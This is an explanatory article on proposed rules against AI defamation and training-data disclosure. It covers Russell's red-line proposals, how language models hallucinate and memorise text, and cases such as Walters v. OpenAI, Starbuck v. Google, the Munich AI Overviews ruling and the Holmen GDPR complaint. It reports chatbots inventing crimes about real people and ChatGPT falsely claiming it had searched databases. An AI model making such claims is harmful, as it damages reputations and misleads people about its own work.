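# Rules against AI defamation and training-data disclosure

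## The two proposed prohibitions and what they would cover

AI defamation and training-data disclosure are two ways an AI system can harm a real person by producing text. Defamation occurs when the system makes a false statement that damages someone's reputation, such as describing a criminal conviction that never happened. Training-data disclosure occurs when it reveals private information from its training data, such as a home address. Existing law already punishes some cases of each, but some AI researchers have suggested prohibiting AI systems from ever doing either, whatever the user asks.

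Both prohibitions appear in *AI red lines*, a March 2025 World Economic Forum article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of a Forum council on the future of AI. The article defines a red line as a boundary that AI systems must not cross and gives nine examples. Some concern disasters, such as a system copying itself without permission or helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Others, including "No defamation of real persons" and "No disseminating private information", concern wrongs to individuals.

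The defamation rule forbids AI-generated content that harms people's reputations "through false and damaging portrayals". It covers fabricated images and recordings as well as text. The privacy rule forbids AI systems to disclose private information to third parties without authorisation, unless the law requires it. It applies to information in the training data and information a system gets from its users. Neither rule defines its main terms. The privacy rule, for instance, does not specify who must authorise a disclosure.

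### Uses and behaviours

Russell and his colleagues divide red lines into two kinds. An unacceptable use is something a person does with an AI system, and the law treats it like other human conduct, mostly by punishing it afterwards. The European Union's AI Act, for example, restricts how people may use AI for video surveillance. An unacceptable behaviour is something the system itself must not do, even to fulfil a user's request. Their example is an AI agent that spies through webcams to complete an otherwise legitimate task. Regulators can treat such behaviour like a fault in a machine, with design requirements before release as well as penalties after it.

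The difference matters for defamation. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a fake news story that accuses his former business partner of theft. He is misusing the system and can face legal action. If the chatbot makes the same accusation in answer to a neutral question about the partner, there is no malicious user to hold responsible. A behavioural rule covers both situations. The second situation is not unusual. Binns and Edwards (2024) point out in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* that generative AI systems often produce statements about real people even when nobody has explicitly asked for them.

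Russell's reason for listing forbidden behaviours, instead of requiring that a system be safe, is that a general-purpose system can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to easily write down what "safe" means. Gu (2025) reported this from a forum in Hong Kong in *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*. Governments can still list some things they definitely do not want, and ask developers to show before release that their systems will not do them.

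A good red line, according to the World Economic Forum article, would have three properties:

- **Clarity:** the rule defines the forbidden behaviour well enough for someone to measure it.
- **Obvious unacceptability:** a breach does severe harm and plainly offends against social norms.
- **Universality:** the rule applies in the same way across contexts, places and times.

Russell and his colleagues also want compliance to be difficult, "well beyond simple output filters". An output filter is a separate program that checks a model's answer before the user sees it and blocks anything it recognises as forbidden, without changing the model itself. A developer who could satisfy the rule with a filter would have little reason to find out why the model makes false accusations. The article's larger purpose is to push developers towards systems whose behaviour they can predict and verify, so it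 calls for monitoring of the whole system, rigorous testing and enforceable accountability.

This last demand does more to improve engineering than to protect the victim. Someone a chatbot has called a thief wants the accusation to stop, and a filter that reliably blocked it would protect her as well as a redesigned model would. Whoever drafts a rule has to decide whether it is meant to improve engineering or protect victims.

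Russell and his colleagues write that including a red line in their list does not mean they advocate putting it into regulation, and they admit that some of their examples lack some of the desired properties. They name defamation as one of these because the law has several grey areas and countries define the offence differently. They raise no such doubt about private information, although the same objection seems to apply. Whether a home address counts as private, and who may authorise its release, also depends on the country and the circumstances.

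*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, proposes drawing one boundary around definitely acceptable behaviour and another around definitely unacceptable behaviour, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them. For defamation, an invented murder conviction would clearly be forbidden and an accurate quotation from a court judgment clearly permitted, while clumsy summaries of real allegations would fall in between. The method looks workable within one legal system, but it would not make different countries draw the boundaries in the same place.

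International campaigns have concentrated on other dangers. In September 2025 two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. Russell signed it. Its examples include AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, self-replication and chatbots that pass themselves off as human, but not defamation or the disclosure of private information. The organisers describe red lines as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree, and defamation is a poor candidate because the law on it differs between states.

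In late 2026, UN officials were still asking for even the broader agreement. Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports Volker Türk's appeal in September. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries in November to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within twelve months. Binding rules on defamation and disclosure seem more likely to come from national law, or from developers themselves, than from a treaty.

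### Russell's earlier version

Russell had made a blunter proposal two years before, in July 2023, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that systems which defame real people "cannot be allowed to remain in the market". *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) gives three cases, all involving ChatGPT. It had falsely stated that an American law professor was guilty of sexual harassment, that an Australian mayor was guilty of bribery, and that an American radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The radio host was already suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Russell wanted regulators to withdraw an offending system immediately and possibly fine its provider. He contrasted this with a voluntary agreement from the same month, in which large AI companies had listed several unacceptable behaviours but promised only to give them "significant attention".

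Russell was more tentative about the second prohibition, writing that a rule "might require" systems not to divulge proprietary or secret information that had accidentally got into their training data. This differs in scope from the 2025 wording because proprietary information is not always private. A copyrighted novel is proprietary but hardly private, while a patient's diagnosis is private even if nobody owns it. A ban on training-data disclosure could protect either kind of material or both. The testimony also differs from the later article on satire. Russell wanted to stop depictions of real people in fictitious events, with an exception for good-faith satire, but the 2025 defamation rule mentions no exception.

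In September 2023 he told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that a single case should be enough to trigger a recall, because if an AI system defames someone once, "it will do it again" (*Large language models*, 2023). He compared this to the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators grounded after it malfunctioned in service. The comparison needs some care because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, but an answer that turns up once in ten thousand attempts will still turn up often if millions of people use the system.

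Russell would put the burden of proof on the developer, as nuclear regulators do. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* concedes that developers of many current language models "probably" cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line, because nobody understands the models' internal workings well enough. A better understanding would probably show that the models do break the rules. An opponent would object that a standard no existing product can meet is really a ban on those products. Russell accepted this in his testimony, saying "so be it" if providers cannot show that their systems meet the criteria.

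### How a language model produces text

Compliance is hard to prove partly because of how developers build these models. A language model calculates how probable each possible next word is, given all the words before it. Most models actually work with tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. In Russell's example, "birthday" is very likely to follow "happy", and "under" is not. To write an answer, the program chooses a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

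In training, the developer runs the model over a vast amount of text and, at each point, slightly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the word that actually came next more probable. The version of ChatGPT that Russell described in 2023 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on several hundred billion words.

Further stages turn this word predictor into a chatbot. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on sample conversations that people were paid to write. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people then rank possible answers, and the developer trains the model to favour the kind they prefer. Russell noted that this makes racist remarks or dangerous advice rarer but does not eliminate them. Developers increasingly use these later stages to improve models' abilities, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an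 international scientific assessment.

The first stage favours the word that followed in the training text, whether or not the text was accurate. When the training text contains little about a subject, the model still assigns a probability to every possible next word, so it can still produce a fluent sentence. If it presents a false statement as fact, researchers call this a hallucination. Russell said in a World Economic Forum podcast that language models are "not in the business of truth". They produce statements that sound like what people say, as many false statements do.

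His Senate testimony gives the example of a medical researcher who asked ChatGPT how common harmful reactions to opioid drugs were. ChatGPT produced a believable summary with figures and four references. Three of the references did not support the claims, and the fourth did not exist, although its supposed authors were real people. When the researcher asked about the fourth, ChatGPT replied that it had been unable to find the article in the academic databases, but it had no internet access at the time and could not have searched them. Developers have worked on hallucination since 2023, and how often it happens now depends heavily on the model and the question.

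A model can also memorise passages from its training data. Most text leaves only a diffuse trace in the model's parameters, but if a passage occurs many times or is distinctive enough, training can make each of its words almost certain to follow the ones before. Recovering a memorised passage by querying the model is called extraction. For example, a model that picks each digit of a ten-digit telephone number at random has a one in ten billion chance of producing the correct number. If training has raised the probability of each correct digit to 99%, the chance of producing the whole number is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 90%. Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security company NCC Group, told the Communications and Digital Committee that models can leak sensitive data from their training material and that academics have studied attacks that make them do it.

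Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which software searches the web or a collection of documents before the model answers and adds what it finds to the model's input. This does not change the model's parameters. Retrieval can supply facts the model would otherwise get wrong, but it can also bring in a page about a different person with the same name.

### One person, two failures

A hypothetical pharmacist, Ottilie Brack, is named in two documents in a model's training data. One is a newspaper report of a trial at which she testified against a colleague who had stolen prescription drugs. The other is a customer list, leaked online, that includes her home address and mobile number.

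A user asks the model who Ottilie Brack is, and it answers that a court convicted her of stealing prescription drugs. Neither document contained that claim. The model combined her name with the words around it in the trial report and produced a plausible, false and very damaging sentence. Another user types the beginning of a line from the customer list, and the model completes it with Brack's correct mobile number.

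The model made up the conviction but reproduced the telephone number from its training data. A remedy for one failure can therefore be useless against the other, or make it worse. Checking each statement against a reliable source would catch the false conviction but not the telephone number, which is accurate. Training on more documents about Brack might make the model more accurate about her life, but it would also give the model more personal details to memorise. Both failures can occur in one answer, if the model attaches her real address to the invented crime.

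A chatbot could also find the customer list in a web search, even if the list was never in its training data. If it then quoted the number, it would disseminate private information, which the World Economic Forum rule forbids, without disclosing anything from its training data.

The same rule covers what users type into a chatbot, but typing something does not normally put it into the model. As Russell told the Lords, developers train nearly all AI systems before release and then switch the learning off. If one of Brack's customers mentions her illness to a chatbot, the company may store the conversation and thieves may steal it, which is a data security risk that any firm with records faces. Training-data disclosure becomes possible only if the developer uses the conversation to train a later model, from which a stranger might extract it.

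## When a false answer about a person creates legal liability

If a chatbot falsely calls someone a criminal, that person can sue the company behind it, but the court will apply defamation rules made for human speakers. These rules vary by country and by American state. The person suing usually has to show that the defendant stated something about them as fact to a third person. The statement must also be false and harmful, and in the United States the defendant must have been at fault.

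Only a few courts have applied these rules to AI-generated text. Of the three people in Russell's Senate testimony, only Mark Walters, the radio host, had a case that reached a judgment, and he lost. Brian Hood, the mayor, and Jonathan Turley, the law professor, complained publicly but never went to trial.

### What a claimant has to prove

"Ottilie Brack stole prescription drugs" is a statement of fact because evidence could show whether it is true, while "Ottilie Brack is a disappointing pharmacist" is an opinion. Judges ask how a reasonable reader would understand the words, not what their author meant, so a model's lack of intentions matters little for this distinction. It is less clear whether a reasonable reader takes a chatbot's answer as fact. Developers warn users that answers may be wrong, and can argue that nobody should have believed the accusation, but that argument is harder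 to make because they also sell these products as sources of information.

A statement counts as published once one person other than its subject has received it. A newspaper prints the same article for every reader and copies survive, whereas a chatbot writes each answer afresh in a private conversation. If Brack asks about herself and the model invents a conviction, only she has seen the accusation. Her customers may have received similar answers, but only the developer's records would show this, and she would normally need a court's help to see them.

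The statement must also identify the claimant, which can be hard to judge when a model has merged two people or companies. In a German case about Google's search summaries, some of the accusations came from a law firm's article about an unrelated business. Google objected that the summary did not name one of the two claimants, a publishing house. In its *Final Judgment* (2026), Munich Regional Court I found both claimants identifiable because the summary named the publisher's online shop and, in brackets, its subsidiary.

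Court records can easily disprove an invented conviction, but a claim that a company ignores its customers' letters is harder to disprove. The outcome can then depend on who has the burden of proof. In the United States, claimants generally have to prove that a statement on a matter of public concern is false, while German courts make the speaker prove the truth of a factual claim that seriously damages a reputation. A developer whose model assembled the claim about the company from anonymous online reviews will struggle to prove it, because the developer has no witnesses.

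Harm can mean lost business, a damaged reputation or distress. Delaware allows claimants to sue over some kinds of defamatory statement without proving a financial loss. Tennessee does not presume any damage, but its courts accept evidence of humiliation or emotional distress. Someone who wants only an order to stop the statement, as the German publishers did, does not have to quantify the loss.

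### Negligence and actual malice

Fault is the hardest element to apply to a machine. American law has two main standards. A private person generally has to prove negligence, meaning that the publisher failed to take reasonable care to avoid the error. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which does not require ill will, only that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court introduced this standard in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964 so that honest mistakes would not ruin people who criticised public officials. Actual malice must be proved by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil test of more likely than not.

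A company knows things only through its staff. Judge Meghan Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, explained that a claimant must ultimately show actual malice in the individuals responsible for the publication. At a newspaper, these would be the reporter and the editor, who read the article before it appeared. Nobody at an AI company reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, and the model has no state of mind that a court could examine instead. The engineers know that the model will sometimes accuse innocent people, but they do not know whom it will accuse or of what.

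A court can still look for human fault elsewhere. Engineers may have designed the system carelessly, managers may have released it too early, or staff may have ignored a complaint. Walters relied mainly on the decision to release ChatGPT. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who is suing Google, relies on the system's design and on complaints that he says the company ignored.

### Walters v. OpenAI

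In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation. *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) calls the allegation entirely fabricated.

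Riehl was an unusually sceptical reader. He sat on the foundation's board, knew that ChatGPT made things up and had seen OpenAI's warnings about this. He also knew that the model's training data predated the lawsuit. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

Georgia trial judge Tracie Cason at first let the case continue without giving detailed reasons, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reported. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, which Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) summarises.

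Cason first held that the answer had no defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, the test is whether readers could reasonably understand a statement as describing "actual facts". She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not, given the warnings and what he knew about the training data. Much of this reasoning depends on who the reader is. A landlord who asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant may never have heard of a training cutoff, and may turn the tenant down without checking. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, remarks that if disclaimers are enough to prevent liability, lawsuits of this kind have no future. The ruling does not clearly establish that disclaimers alone are enough, because Riehl had several other reasons to doubt the answer.

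Cason also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew the program hallucinated. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because anyone operating a language model would be liable for every error, however careful they had been. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's precautions led the industry, and Walters did not call an expert to contradict him.

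Walters was a public figure, with a radio audience of 1.2 million for each quarter-hour, so even proof of negligence would not have been enough. An analysis by AEI, a Washington think tank, highlights Cason's explanation of actual malice. Somebody at OpenAI had to be aware that "the specific challenged output itself" was probably false, and a general awareness that ChatGPT makes mistakes did not count. This is close to impossible to show for an accusation the model has just composed for the first time.

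The third ground was damages. Walters admitted he had suffered none, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction. His lawyer told reporters they were considering their options, according to the ABA Journal.

The case is a weak precedent. A claimant who had lost customers and could produce an expert witness and a reader who believed the accusation could get a different result, and a Georgia trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. Goldman's criticism of the negligence reasoning would apply even to a stronger claim. If judges measure care by industry practice, a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets its own standard, while smaller developers may be unable to afford the same precautions. The parties would also have to argue about what counts as the industry and whether a newer technique should already be standard practice.

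Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may be a stronger claimant. It sued Google in March 2025 over AI-generated statements about a nonexistent lawsuit by the state's attorney general. The company says it lost customers as a result. If it can prove this, and if the court treats it as a private business, it will avoid two of Walters's main difficulties. The marketing news site PPC Land reported the filing but no judgment in its June 2026 review of the American cases.

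### Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck's dispute with Google began in December 2023. According to his legal complaint, Google's chatbot Bard had falsely linked him to a white supremacist and, when asked, would argue for his execution. He objected on the social network X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him that day. She wrote in February 2024 that she had tried and failed to help, and had resigned. By then Google had merged Bard with its newer AI system, Gemini.

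Starbuck wrote to Google again on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both letters. He is suing over 22 statements made between 14 August and 17 October. They include claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had been convicted of violating a restraining order and that he had shot a man in the leg. Four link him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google does not argue that any of the statements are true. According to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, a spokesman said the suit mostly concerned Bard errors that the company had addressed in 2023, but the 22 statements all date from 2025.

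Google asked the court to dismiss the case, and on 24 July 2026 Adams refused. At this stage, a Delaware judge must accept the claimant's factual allegations and decide only whether the claim could possibly succeed. Federal courts apply a stricter test, which requires the claim to be plausible. Her ruling therefore lets Starbuck seek evidence from Google, a process called discovery, but gives little indication of who will win.

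Google argued first that Starbuck could not say who had received the statements. His evidence was thin: two people he did not name had approached him about things they had read in Google's AI products, and Google's AI had told him that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that the complaint relied on the AI for this number while describing it as a habitual source of falsehoods. Adams replied that the system could conceivably track its users and have reported the number correctly, and that Starbuck could try to prove this later.

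Adams gave a similar answer on actual malice. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" intended to damage people with whom Google executives disagree politically. Google suspected that someone had manipulated the chatbot into saying so. Adams thought it possible that the system had examined its own programming and described it accurately. "Sensational as that theory may be", she wrote, she would not disregard it before discovery. The bias was still only an allegation when Calvert (2026) discussed it in September in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*.

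The theory looks technically weak. A model generates answers about its own design the same way it generates answers about Starbuck, by predicting one word after another. It does not normally have access to its source code, its engineers' emails or a count of the users who have received a given claim. A company can give a model some of this information by connecting it to a database or adding instructions to its input, so a confession could be accurate. But a user can often get a yes from a chatbot by repeatedly asking whether its maker is biased. Google's training data, instructions to the model, internal messages and usage records would be better evidence, and Starbuck may get access to them through discovery.

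The letters to the legal department are a more promising basis for actual malice. If they described particular accusations and reached staff who could have stopped those accusations but did nothing, then someone at Google knew about them. Google objected that Starbuck had not told the court what the letters contained, but Adams noted that Google had not produced them either.

Since all 22 statements came after the second letter, the letters could have warned Google only about earlier versions of them. Knowledge would be fairly easy to infer for a claim that kept returning, such as the one about the Capitol, if the letters mentioned it. Inferring it would be much harder for the shooting, which appears only in the last statement on the list, two months after the second letter. Starbuck would then have to argue that repeated complaints about invented crimes put Google on notice that more could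 follow. Cason's reasoning in Georgia weighs against that argument, though in that case nobody had warned OpenAI about false claims concerning Walters.

Adams declined to consider Google's warnings to users at this stage because she had no evidence of which warning had appeared to which user, or how prominently. Google can raise the point again after discovery.

### Section 230

Neither American ruling decided whether developers have a defence under Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". If a user posts a false accusation on a social network, the victim can sue the user but generally not the network, even if the network knew about the post. The protection does not cover content that the service helped to create, because the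 statute counts anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it.

Law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss the Starbuck case in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) and conclude that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. When a chatbot invents a conviction, the accusation originates with the chatbot rather than with another person. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, but the Court did not decide the question.

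A developer could argue that the model learned everything from texts by other people and wrote the false statement only because a user asked for it. This defence seems weak when the model invented a crime, since the same argument would excuse any author who had read other books. It is stronger when a chatbot finds a web page and quotes it word for word, which is close to what a search engine does. A summary falls in between, because the developer could plausibly say that the page's author provided a false accusation that was already on the page, but not one that the model added.

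Google sought dismissal of Starbuck's case only on the grounds of damages, publication and actual malice, so Adams had no reason to rule on Section 230. A Section 230 ruling in favour of developers would protect them even from victims who had repeatedly reported a false statement and could prove that they had lost their jobs because of it.

### German courts on AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are short AI-generated summaries that appear with search results and link to web pages. On 20 January 2026, someone searched for the online shop Verlagshaus24 together with *Betrugsmasche*, the German word for a scam. Google's autocomplete suggests this word to people who type the shop's name. The overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It mentioned subscription traps, demands for money from customers who had already paid, and frequent changes of name.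 An overview six days later also mentioned bills for telephone calls that had never taken place.

On 2 February the publisher and its subsidiary sent Google a lawyer's letter, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February a search still produced much the same accusations. Two weeks later Google asked for more information. The overview eventually changed, and the new version included a warning not to confuse the business with the dubious one. On 28 May the Munich court issued a preliminary injunction that barred Google from repeating most of the claims. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000.

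Google compared the overviews to ordinary search results. Germany's highest civil court had held in 2018 that a search engine has to act only once someone has notified it of an infringement that is obvious at first glance. The reasoning was that search engines are essential for using the internet and cannot check every page they link to. The Munich judges refused to extend this to AI Overviews, for several reasons:

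- The overview arranged material from different websites in its own words and under its own headings.
- Some claims appeared in none of the linked pages, including the connection to other companies.
- Only Google could influence the algorithms that produced the text.
- People can search the internet perfectly well without AI Overviews.

They concluded that the text was Google's own statement, so Google could not use the hosting exemption in the EU's Digital Services Act, which protects companies that merely store other people's content. They were also concerned about victims. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites, because those owners had never made the accusations. If Google were responsible only for obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a false claim that took some investigation to disprove.

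Google's lawyers also argued that users could follow the links and would know not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered with a rule from press law that makes a newspaper liable for a false front-page headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The judges added that overviews would be far less useful if everybody recognised them as unreliable and had to check every link. The overview in this case contained no warning about its reliability, so the judgment does not fully settle what effect a prominent warning would have. The remark about usefulness suggests that these judges would have given one little weight.

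The injunction did not cover the claim that the companies worked with a particular debt collector. That claim was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers had not proved it false. The judges also refused to ban a statement about unethical selling, which appeared in neither overview. They classed some of the other statements as opinions, which German law protects more strongly than factual claims, but banned these too because they had no true factual basis. They reasoned that an opinion composed by an algorithm does not express anyone's convictions, so Google's freedom of expression carried less weight than a human critic's would.

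Developers may struggle most with the court's treatment of corrections. Google said the disputed text no longer appeared. The judges replied that its algorithms might produce the text again, and that Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did. The court did not ask whether anyone at Google had known the claims were false, because a German injunction against a false statement does not require fault. A public figure suing in the United States would have to prove fault, and could have lost on the same evidence.

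The judgment leaves some doubt about liability before a complaint. The judges considered whether a duty to check an overview might arise only after someone points out a possible violation, but did not need to decide because the publishers had complained twice. They did say the duty should extend beyond obvious violations, since Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting the websites.

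The ruling is provisional. Google said it planned to appeal, according to the Utah Independent's *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*, and a few days later, in June, MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported that the company was contesting the ruling. A higher court could still disagree about whose statement an overview is.

In September 2025, a Frankfurt court had refused an injunction sought by plastic surgeons over an AI Overview on medical procedures. According to PPC Land, the judges found that the text was not false when read in full. They accepted that Google could in principle be liable for an objectively wrong overview. The Frankfurt and Munich courts therefore differ less than their results suggest. A few days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II also ruled on AI-generated search answers, but its decision,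 *52 O 62/26 eV* (2026), concerns trademark and competition claims about imitation perfumes, so it is of limited use for defamation.

As companies, the publishers could not rely on European data-protection law, which protects only living people. Individuals can use it, and a Norwegian, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, has complained to a regulator under that law about a false murder accusation. The EU's AI Act did not help the publishers either, since it would only have allowed them to complain to a supervisory authority.

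### Proposals for assigning responsibility

Volokh's *Large Libel Models* proposes a notice-and-blocking system. The victim tells the developer about a specific false statement, and the developer must then take reasonable steps to stop its model from repeating it. A developer that does nothing after receiving notice can be liable even to a public figure, because it knows the statement is false. The proposal requires no new theory of machine intentions, and developers have to correct only the errors that someone has reported.

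Blocking a false answer after a complaint has practical weaknesses. A model can repeat an accusation in many different words, so a filter that looks for one sentence will miss most versions. A filter that blocks every mention of Brack and theft would also block the true story of how she testified against a thief. Developers would also have to judge complaints, since somebody with a real fraud conviction could report it as a hallucination, and a cautious company might suppress the truth to avoid a lawsuit. Blocking also can't undo harm that happened before the victim complained, such as the loss of a job after an employer read the accusation.

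Negligence law can cover harm that a false answer causes before anyone complains, because the developer's duty to take care already applies. It can also require different precautions for different products, so a medical search tool and a fiction generator need not meet the same standard. The main objection is that proving a case is expensive. Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, lost his suit against OpenAI partly because he could not show what a careful developer would have done, and most private people have fewer resources than he did. Published industry standards would make this easier to show, although the largest companies would probably write them.

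Design-defect liability comes from the law on dangerous products. The claimant has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the harm, which might be a chatbot that refuses to say someone has a criminal conviction unless it has found a source for the claim. This approach comes closest to the engineering changes Russell wants.

The alternative design also has drawbacks that a court would have to weigh. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers about criminal convictions, of which 20 are false. A source check stops 18 of the false answers but also 98 of the 980 true ones, perhaps because the records are not online. It therefore blocks more than five true answers for each false one. A court that cares mainly about the people accused would call this design reasonable, while one that cares about journalists and employers might not. Product liability also developed around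 physical goods and physical injuries, and American courts have been reluctant to apply it to ideas in books. Even if a court treated an answer as a product, the claimant would probably still have to satisfy the constitutional rules on fault.

Under strict liability, the developer would pay for every false and damaging answer, so there would be no dispute about whether it had taken enough care. The argument for this rule is that the company earns money from the system and can spread the cost of errors across its customers, while the victim did not choose the system or the risk. Cason objected that even a careful developer could not avoid liability. Russell would presumably accept that, but American courts would have to depart from their requirement of fault.

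Notice and blocking seems the easiest of these to justify, because a company that has received a specific, well-supported complaint can hardly claim it did not know about the false answer. But private people may not learn of a false answer until they have lost a job over it, so they also need some form of negligence or design liability, and help with the cost of proving it.

The table shows what each approach would require of a developer.

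| Approach | When the developer is liable | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence (US law, private people) | It failed to take reasonable care, and a false answer did harm | Take precautions at least as good as those of comparable companies, and keep records of them |
| Actual malice (US law, public figures) | Responsible staff knew that a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility | Pass complaints to people who can act on them, and investigate each reported falsehood |
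| Section 230, if it covers generated text | Not liable for text that a court attributes to someone else | Nothing, as far as defamation law is concerned |
| Munich Regional Court I | Its system produced a false and damaging statement, whether or not anyone was at fault | Compare answers with their sources, be able to prove damaging claims, and promise to pay a penalty for any repetition |
| Notice and blocking | It failed to take reasonable steps after a specific complaint | Receive complaints, check whether they are justified, and stop reworded versions as well as exact repeats |
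| Design-defect liability | A reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm | Test alternative designs, and record how many false and true answers each one stops |
| Strict liability | Any false and damaging answer reached a third person | Prevent such answers, or pay compensation for each one |

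## When disclosure of training data breaks the law

Three different laws could apply to the two documents about Ottilie Brack. Her address and mobile number are personal data, the newspaper owns the copyright in its trial report, and the customer list may be a trade secret of the shop that compiled it. If a model reproduced both documents, Brack, the newspaper and the shop could all complain, but each would have to prove something different.

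Copyright protects the newspaper's wording but not the facts it reported, so a model may describe the trial in other words. Data-protection law covers facts about Brack however the model phrases them. Trade-secret law protects the customer list only while it remains secret, and someone had put it online before the developer collected it.

### Accuracy, rectification and erasure

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in the European Union and in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. It defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and the information does not have to be true. The statement "Ottilie Brack stole prescription drugs" relates to her just as her telephone number does. The regulation also requires companies to correct inaccurate personal data, a requirement that would make no sense if the definition excluded false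 statements.

Article 5(1)(d) requires a company to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct errors without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to have false information about them rectified. Article 17 gives them a right to erasure on certain grounds, for instance if the company had no lawful basis for using the data. Brack's mobile number is correct, so she could not ask for rectification, but she might be entitled to erasure. The right to erasure does not apply when the data is needed for freedom of expression and information, so the colleague who really did steal the drugs probably could not have a recent report of his trial erased.

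Someone who wants an error corrected under these rules does not have to prove that it harmed their reputation or that anyone else read it. Brack could complain to a data-protection regulator about an invented conviction even if only she had seen it.

### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It produced a story in which he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, whose bodies were found in a pond near Trondheim in December 2020. In the story, he had also tried to kill his third son and was serving 21 years in prison, Norway's maximum sentence. The crimes and the prison sentence were false, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and does have three sons, and he said the age gap between them was roughly right, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

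On 20 March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on Holmen's behalf to Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data-protection authority. noyb (2025) argues that OpenAI breached the duty of accuracy, and treats the company's warning that answers may be wrong as an admission that it cannot comply. That inference goes too far, because a company can take every reasonable step and still make mistakes. noyb has a better point when it objects that Holmen told OpenAI about the false answer and got a template reply.

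The complaint asks Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the answer and to fine-tune (further train) the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It also asks for a restriction on the use of his data during the investigation, and suggests a fine. Fine-tuning for accuracy is an awkward request for a private person, because a model trained on Holmen's real biography would contain more of his personal data. It would probably be better for the model to respond that it has no information about him.

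OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that it had since added online search, which improves accuracy. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb accepts that ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer, but objects that the false data may still be in the model. When noyb complained in 2024 that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block it in answers to certain prompts. noyb argues that the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as well as to data it shows to users.

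It is hard to say what would remain in Holmen's case. ChatGPT probably made up the murder story, and the older model may still have the same probabilities that produced it, even if search results now make the product less likely to repeat it.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* describes failed attempts to reproduce the answer with ChatGPT and four other chatbots. The outlet noted that Holmen's earlier prompts could have influenced the reply, which nobody could rule out without the full chat history. noyb said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats was off and that other accounts could produce the same answer, but it did not publish evidence for this. Even if Holmen had mentioned his sons earlier, which would explain the correct details, the murder claims would still be false and the answer would still be information about him.

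Procedure has taken up much of the time since then. Under the GDPR, a company deals mostly with the regulator of the European country where it has its main establishment, which for OpenAI would be Ireland. noyb tried to avoid this by complaining only about the American company, and argued that the Dublin office mainly handled sales and made no real decisions about the model. But by June 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission was the lead authority. In about November 2026, a year and eight months after filing, noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending. The complaint about the date of birth had likewise moved to Ireland, from Austria, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists it as pending 19 months after filing.

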